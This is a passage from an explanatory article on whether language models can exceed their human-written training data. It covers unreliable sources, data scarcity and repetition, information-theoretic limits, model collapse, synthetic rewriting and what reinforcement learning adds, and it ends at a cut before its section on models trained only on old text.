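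A model may still use an unreliable source after being told which one it is. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and disregard the unreliable one. A Reddit post paired with material from Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Models may judge a source better by its track record than by its name. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites an experiment in which models adjusted their trust after seeing how other models had performed in earlier interactions.

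### When wrong text limits a model

A dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether wrong text will limit a model, because that depends on the question. A model can learn the right answer from text that is mostly wrong if the errors are scattered. It can also learn a subject from a dataset with many errors if people who know the subject wrote most of the text about it. But even if a dataset is mostly accurate, a model can get a question wrong when most of the relevant documents repeat the same mistake.

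Even then, the model may have stored the right answer. In Krestnikov's experiment with the false rule, the model still assigned nearly half of the probability to the correct solution, although it often produced a wrong one. If experts give the right answer in a recognisable setting, such as a medical journal, a prompt or post-training may lead the model to give that answer. The model may also rule out a popular error by calculating the answer or detecting a conflict with other facts.

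It is much harder for a model to be more accurate than its sources when they are all wrong and nothing else in the text reveals the mistake. A vote can only choose among answers that somebody has given, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their chess result is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts. This is still a limit of the dataset, because new evidence could correct the error. In chess, a program can get that evidence from the results of games it plays against itself.

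## Can machine-written text add anything to human text?

Language models can write much faster than people can, and developers already train new models on some of their output. If this text is useful, models could keep improving after developers run out of suitable human text. But a model that learned from human text may have nothing to add to it, and its mistakes could make the next model worse.

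### How much human text is left

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also estimated that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 (80% confidence interval). The token estimate includes an allowance for training on the same text several times, which raised it by a factor of two to five.

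Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then moved the prediction to a later date, partly because carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than books and scientific papers, turned out to be at least as good for training.

Late 2026 is near the start of the predicted period, but leading developers publish too little about their training text for outsiders to know whether any of them has reached the limit. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much text a model could use from the computation available to train it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the 10^26 operations that a leading model might use are enough for about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But developers often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. At 2,000 tokens per parameter,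 the same computation would be enough for about 180 trillion tokens.

The supply of text also grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Text in some languages is much scarcer. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

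### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that several passes did little harm, and the scaling law they proposed assumes that extra passes never raise the loss. Kim and colleagues found that extra passes eventually do raise it. When they trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text, its loss on unseen text fell at first, then rose as the model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of those documents that didn't help it predict others. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

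The team got better results by increasing weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks every parameter towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it. With about 30 times the usual weight decay for the largest models, the loss kept falling as models grew. The fitted curve levels off at 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models brought the limit down to 3.27 nats. The best method combined averaging with larger models, and the team estimates that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

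*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) increased the number of useful passes by changing other settings. With 1 billion tokens of text and a conventional batch size, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 8 passes. A batch is the group of passages that the training program processes before each adjustment of the parameters. Smaller batches raised the number of useful passes to 20. They make the adjustments noisier, which seems to discourage overfitting. Further changes, such as joining the documents together differently on each pass, raised the number to 32. Together, the changes reduced the loss from 3.12 to 2.95. A 153-million-parameter model could benefit from 240 passes instead of 40.

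These experiments used very small datasets, and small batches make training slow because each adjustment has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way could take more than 20 years. We also can't multiply Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens by 5.17, since that estimate already allows for some repetition. Repeating text can help a model memorise a rare fact, but it can't teach the model a fact that isn't in the text.

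Kim and colleagues also trained a new model to imitate an existing one of the same size and design. The new model had a lower loss than the existing one. This is surprising because the existing model had learned from only the same 200 million tokens, so it had no other information to pass on.

### The objection from information theory

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out any benefit from machine-written text. Let W be something we want to know about the world, X the text people wrote about it, and Y anything produced from X, such as a summary, a trained model or that model's output. If Y depends on W only through X, then

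I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and X is a written record that is right 90% of the time. The record provides 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Copying the record a thousand times, rewording it or training a model on it cannot raise that figure.

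The proof takes two lines. We can split the information that X and Y together provide about W in two ways:

I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y)

The second term on the left is what Y adds for someone who already has X. It is zero by assumption. Since the last term on the right can't be negative, I(W; Y) can't be greater than I(W; X).

In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply this to a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Each new version can contain at most as much information about the world as the version before. In practice they expect it to contain less, because training is imperfect and every sample of text is finite.

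The theorem assumes that nothing else in the process provides information about W. If there is an outside signal S, such as the result of running a computer program or a grade from a fixed judge, the limit rises to

I(W; X) + I(W; S | X)

A model can write many candidate programs, test them and train on those that work. Li and colleagues stress that the feedback used to choose training examples has to stay independent of the model. In one of their experiments, a model inferred the standards that answers had to meet, judged answers by them and trained on its own earlier judgements. It became stricter with every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

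But an outside signal doesn't fully explain why machine-written text can help. Li and colleagues count a proof checker as a source of new information, yet its verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules of logic. Someone who knew the rules and had unlimited time could work out the verdict, so strictly speaking it provides no information.

The inequality's measure of information does not account for how long it takes to work something out. For example, if a 300-digit number is the product of two primes, the number alone determines what those primes are. By this measure, a document that gives the number already contains all the information about its factors. Writing the factors down therefore adds no information, even though it greatly helps a reader who would otherwise need an enormous amount of computation to find them.

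### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop a measure of information that takes computation into account. They start from three claims that classical information theory supports but that seem to conflict with experience.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from its rules alone, acquired strategies that take up megabytes, even though, according to information theory, a deterministic calculation can't add information. The theory also says that the total information in a dataset doesn't depend on the order in which we read it. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, and multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

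Predicting a text can require a skill that writing it did not. Someone writing a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name must work it out from those clues. The researchers use this example, from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to answer the remaining claim, that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated it.

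Finzi and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because the classical theory assumes unlimited computation. They instead consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log2(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn from the data, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

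A million fair coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign heads and tails equal probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy or epiplexity. Text has a lot of both, because a good predictor has to capture grammar, facts and styles, and the next word is often still uncertain.

Nobody can search through every possible program, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls:

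epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss at that point − final loss)

One estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the loss on new data falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or 1 million bits. Random data gives an area of zero because the loss never falls. Very simple data gives a small area because the loss falls almost at once. The estimate is usually several times higher than that of a slower, more rigorous method, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

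For data that follow a scaling law, the researchers derive a formula for this area. With the constants from the 2022 loss formula, it gives about 6 trillion bits, or 0.8 terabytes, for 300 trillion tokens of text. That is about 1% of the text's total information and would fill about 3 trillion parameters at 2 bits each. The estimate is very rough because it depends on the same uncertain constants as the earlier loss estimates.

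### Three simple rules

To show that computation can create learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is just a list of eight outputs. The team compared three rules:

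| Left, centre, right | Rule 15 | Rule 30 | Rule 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They then trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, without giving them the steps in between. For all three rules, the first row determines the last, so under classical theory the last row adds no information.

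Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After an even number of steps the reversals cancel out, so the final row is the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Rule 30 looks just as simple, but its output is so disordered that the models made no progress. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, and epiplexity was high. This rule produces patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model that learns them can partly predict the result.

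Nobody wrote these regularities into rule 54, and listing its eight outputs doesn't reveal them. A model with enough computation doesn't need them. In another experiment, the team let some models write out the intermediate rows. With little computation, these models did worse than those that predicted the last row directly. Beyond a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule step by step. The amount of structure in the same data can therefore differ greatly between observers.

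This result describes what models learned in practice, and a transformer's failure to predict rule 30 doesn't prove that no efficient program could predict it. The researchers have proved, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that datasets with growing epiplexity exist, but their proof guarantees only very slow growth.

Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to the task. They trained some models on chess games written with the moves first, and others on games written with the final position first. Putting the position first raised epiplexity, since the model had to work out how the game had reached it. The models trained this way were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

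All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality. A machine can write down consequences of what people already know, such as factors, proofs or the patterns of rule 54, and a new model can learn from them. But no amount of computation on existing text can reveal the year a town was founded if nothing in the text depends on that year.

### How rare cases disappear

Machine-written text can also harm the models trained on it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when they train repeatedly on text from earlier models, a problem researchers call model collapse. This may already matter for ordinary web data. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation Pew, which found signs of machine writing on over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out.

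Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain town, and that a perfect model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them does. If the next model trains only on these documents, neither it nor any later model trained only on its output can learn about the town. A city mentioned in one document out of ten would almost certainly appear in the new documents.

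The way models choose words speeds this up. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that common sampling settings favour probable text, so even a perfect model would write too little about unusual things. A low temperature can make a model more accurate than its sources, but it also removes less common text from the training data the model writes for later models. If each round of training keeps 90% of the previous round's variation, about 35% is left after ten rounds.

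Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, looked at what happens early in this process. In each of five rounds, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy on the 20% of questions it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80%.

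The team traced the growing confidence to two choices in the training procedure. The model trained on each answer twice, and the program that sampled its answers excluded unlikely words. When the team changed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed the same for five rounds, although they ran this version only once. This result agrees with a mathematical argument that a model trained on exact samples of its own output should not change on average. But rare cases can still disappear by chance. In the town example, the expected number of mentions stays at one in 1,000, but the actual number can fall to zero and never recover.

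### Adding text instead of replacing it

In these examples, each model trains only on the newest machine-written text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), instead kept all the earlier text, both human and machine-written, and added new machine-written text each time. Errors rose at first, then levelled off.

Errors accumulate when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose each model estimates one number, such as people's average height, from n measurements, and the first model's measurements are real and have variance σ². The first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. Each model then generates n new measurements with the same variance σ² around its own estimate. If the next model uses only these, every generation adds another σ²/n, so the error variance after G generations is Gσ²/n, which grows without limit as G increases.

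Now suppose that each model averages all the measurements so far. In generation g, the newest batch makes up only 1/g of the data, so it adds just σ²/(n × g²) to the variance. The total is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of result to a wider range of statistical models. The limit holds even though the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

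This addresses the fear of endless decline, but it doesn't make machine-written text useful. In the height example, even the models that keep all the data have more error than the first, which used only real measurements. Adding the same number of new real measurements instead of generated ones would have reduced the error towards zero.

The distinction helps explain an apparent disagreement. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyzes simplified models mathematically and finds that mixing real data with synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It also finds that collapse can be worse in larger models. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Errors can stop growing but remain higher than they would have been with human text alone.

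Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* that tried a different remedy. The method matches the one in the *ForTIFAI* preprint. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues changed training to ignore any token to which the model already gives a very high probability, for example above 90%. Models write many such tokens, so ignoring them shifts training towards less predictable text. The models could then be trained on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

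This delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. The experiment added new human text at each of its six stages, and models trained in the ordinary way still deteriorated. This result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because at every stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and its version replaced the original. The models also made ten passes through the data at each stage. Sumit and colleagues found that even two passes made a model overconfident, so some of the damage may have come from repetition.

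The web is closer to the case where text accumulates, since old pages mostly remain available. People also choose which machine-written text to publish and correct some of it, which gives the next model some information that didn't come from a model. The risk is probably greater for subjects where people have stopped writing their own text, because new pages may only repeat what earlier models produced.

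### Rewriting web pages

Developers can have a model rewrite human documents to make them clearer or to present the same material in another form. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

The human text came from unfiltered web pages. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrote some pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. The researchers trained models on each kind of text alone and on mixtures with ordinary web pages, then measured their loss on human text from 15 other sources.

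Rewritten pages alone were no better than the original web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. A mixture with one third textbooks also overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks did not.

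The mixture may work because rewriting makes some material easier to learn but loses details, which the ordinary pages still provide. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixtures beat purely synthetic text with every prompt it tested. The improvement was mostly on tests of everyday language and common sense, where models trained only on synthetic text were weak.

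Some of the benefit could have come from what Mistral already knew. It had learned from a great deal of other text, so the process was not closed in the way the data processing inequality requires. But if its knowledge were the main cause, we would expect the textbooks to have helped most, since Mistral had to supply nearly all of their content. Kang and colleagues also found that using models larger than about 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting didn't necessarily produce better training text.

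The size of the speed-up probably depends on the poor quality of the original web pages, because filtering them would have removed some of the same clutter. But rewriting can also help when good text is available. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, replacing half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages raised the overall test score by 1.17 points, to 12.99. Developers could therefore use pages they now discard, which would increase the supply of training text without people having to write more.

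The experiments by Kang and colleagues covered only one generation of machine-written text, and the benefit may not carry over to the largest models. Larger models tolerated a smaller share of rewritten text, and adding textbooks seemed to help them less. Average loss is also a poor measure of whether a model knows rare facts. Rewording a page can help a model recall a fact stated there, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the page nor the rewriting model.

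## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

In reinforcement learning, something outside the model scores its attempts at a problem, so the model can get evidence it couldn't get from rewritten text. Researchers disagree about whether models gain new abilities this way or only use their old ones more reliably.

### Learning from a checked answer

Suppose a model is training on a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. It writes eight solutions, and a simple program gives 1 to each solution that ends in 42 and 0 to the rest. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training program then calculates an advantage for each solution:

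advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters, without showing the model how to solve the problem, to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.

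If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that the method can teach something entirely new.

The new information in reinforcement learning comes from the scores. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model writes the solutions itself, so without scores they contain nothing that would help it improve. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time, because failure is then almost certain. In one of the paper's experiments, a model attempted each of 7,500 school-level word problems four times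 in each of three passes, so the scores contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

The team then tested how small a change could still improve the model. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes and control fixed adjustments to the network. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, so some of this gain may depend on details such as the prompt or the answer format. But across six mathematics tests, the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the parameters were trained. Because 26 bytes can store only about 23 founding years, most of the skill behind these gains must already have been in the pretrained model.

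### AlphaZero

Reinforcement learning can also create an ability without human examples, as it did in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random parameters and the rules of the game. For any position, its network estimates the probability of each move and the likely result. A search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted result closer to the actual one.

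AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on games against itself, which 5,000 specialised chips generated. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own. The language models trained on games by weak players never got much past a rating of 1500. Since AlphaZero played far better than that, their ceiling did not come from chess or from neural networks in general.

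A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaZero did. Even random chess games have winners and losers, so AlphaZero could learn from its earliest games, but a network that writes random tokens would almost never solve a mathematics problem. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, and what it discovers depends on what it is already likely to produce. The feedback is also less informative. Dwarkesh Patel explains in the introduction to his interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* that the search in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, suggests a better move at every turn. In basic reinforcement learning for language models, which of more than 100,000 tokens mattered must be determined from one final result.

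Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to open-ended subjects, because no simple program can decide whether an essay is good or a business plan is wise. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Much of the new information therefore still comes from people.

### Counting successes in many attempts

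To distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of an old one, researchers give a model many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, that figure falls to 0.03%. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 50% is called sharpening, because the model already found the solution occasionally. If the chance started at one in a million, training that raises it to 50% has, for practical purposes, taught the model something new.

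Sharpening can also lower a model's pass@k when k is large. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training changes this to 90% on one and 0.01% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 51%.

No sharp boundary separates teaching a model new abilities from bringing out old ones. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve almost any problem. Saying that a model "cannot" solve a problem therefore only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

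### Where the original models overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments covered six tests and models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. When models were given more attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, the original models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts, then moved ahead. On a test called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

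Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve nearly all the problems it could solve afterward. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Some successes at large k could be lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the team read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On one test of school-level problems, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, as did five of six clear cases from AIME. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. Guessing may have inflated the original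 models' scores, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 20 released models that had already learned to write out long reasoning before reinforcement learning. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often the models finished before reaching it. Where the original model had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mostly from answering correctly more often. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test, after subtracting the reverse cases.

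Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and their advantage held up on only 3.5% of them, about five problems.

These findings don't show that reinforcement learning only makes a model's most probable answers more common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with a sampling method that favours the solutions to which a 4-billion-parameter model already assigns the highest probability. On 120 AIME problems, the method brought no consistent gain over always choosing the most probable token.

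They then let the original model write the solutions, but wherever its most likely token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the original model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Training had taught the model to make different choices at a few points, and the original model could already write most of what followed.

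### Solving what the original model never solved

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the training text could not have contained solutions in that notation. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family and failed every time, so its average success rate was probably below 0.02%.

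Training with pass-or-fail scores made no progress because every attempt failed. Giving partial credit for each test case a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps. The team then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to pass-or-fail scores. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model could solve every test puzzle, which is too large a change to describe well as sharpening existing abilities.

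The new skills did not transfer to every kind of problem. In a related set of tasks, models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They did fairly well on harder versions and on new combinations of familiar features, but poorly on cases that needed a different approach. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also found that models can recombine what they learn. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, leaving out every puzzle whose solution had a certain form. The model still learned to produce that form, which it had very rarely used correctly before this training.

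ProRL reported that training for thousands of steps helped a model solve letter puzzles on which it had done poorly. In the follow-up, *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that progress stopped after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem and resumed when they raised the number to 512. The pass@k formula suggests one reason, since a solution with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts but in 40% of groups of 512.

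Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a simplified model of a single training step. When training makes the correct answers in a group of attempts more probable, correct answers that the model didn't try can become less probable. Larger groups miss fewer correct answers. This may also be why the models that Yue and colleagues studied lost some solutions, although increasing the group size from 8 to 32 attempts helped those models only slightly.

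Cai and colleagues got around the lack of successful attempts by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions were new training text, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, but they covered at most 60 problems.

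### Training length, tasks or the number of attempts?

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution only if both its steps and its answer were correct.

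Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with up to 20 operations, by as much as 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

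Reinforcement learning still needed a little relevant pretraining data to build on. The team also tested whether models could apply their skills to problems set in a different context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed when the new context made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, but worked when simple examples from it made up 1%.

These results are consistent with the other studies, because Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers heavily, whereas the factory puzzles were new. The number of attempts allowed affects whether researchers count an ability as new, but a model that goes from no successes in 128 attempts to solving every puzzle has done more than sharpen an ability it already had.

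Longer training is sometimes necessary. The factory experiment would have looked like a failure if it had stopped after 400 steps. On logic problems, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that doubling the depth of reasoning multiplied the training steps needed by about 2 to 6, depending on the complexity of the logic. But longer training isn't enough. One of Yang's 20 models was a later version of ProRL, and when it was tested at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. Except for the sampling of a few larger models, these experiments used far less computation than leading developers can, so they do not establish how far reinforcement learning can go.

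### Subjects without a checker

In June 2026, the venture capitalist Martín Casado suggested that models may be limited by human-written data because reinforcement learning doesn't generalise. If he is right, models could surpass people in chess or in mathematics, where they proved new theorems in 2026, but remain limited by that data in subjects where no program can check their answers.

Reinforcement learning on one set of tasks can improve a model's performance on others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six other tests by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, though all of that work could still be checked. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved at non-mathematical tasks,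 while models trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at them.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on mathematics transfers to open-ended requests, and the reverse. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems scored by an automatic checker, and another on open-ended requests scored by a reward model. The table gives their scores in percent. MATH-500 and AIME test mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and the last two columns show how often another language model preferred their answers to a comparison model's.

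| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training clearly improved the open-ended answers, so reinforcement learning does generalise to some extent. But the gain was limited. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did about as well on the open-ended tests as the one trained on mathematics. The original model also hadn't been trained as an assistant, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to give clear, complete answers.

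Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise sound reasoning. If so, a model could learn without an exact checker, but only to the extent that the reward model's judgements are accurate.

Language models are still unreliable judges of writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard model judges consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent prose by models. A model trained on their scores would learn to write worse. The paper's remedy is to train a reward model to recognise expert writing, so the quality of human examples matters again.

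## Can a model find what was unknown when its training text was written?

After reinforcement learning, a model could solve factory puzzles that it had previously failed 128 times, but people had designed those puzzles. It is harder to test whether a model can discover something that nobody knew when its training text was written.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

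Five other researchers published a more detailed version in May 2026. A committee would choose a past breakthrough and collect everything known before it. The committee would then give the system a problem that scientists of the time faced, such as the strange behaviour of light, without hinting at which evidence later turned out to matter. The system could ask for experiments, and human assistants would supply the results of any that scientists of the period could have carried out. The system would pass if its answer matched or improved on the historical discovery.

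Ordinary models can't take this test, because their training text includes the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small experiment. A 20-billion-parameter model received five pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one in each pair that was a reinterpretation. Three pairs came from real episodes, such as relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, and the researchers constructed the other two. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the real names were kept, but in 48%, no better than chance, when every name was replaced. It still picked relativity every time after the names were replaced, because the theory's best-known formula is recognisable from the algebra alone.

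The names also raised accuracy on the two constructed pairs, from 25% to 83%, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing what the terms mean rather than remembering how the history turned out.

### Models trained only on old text

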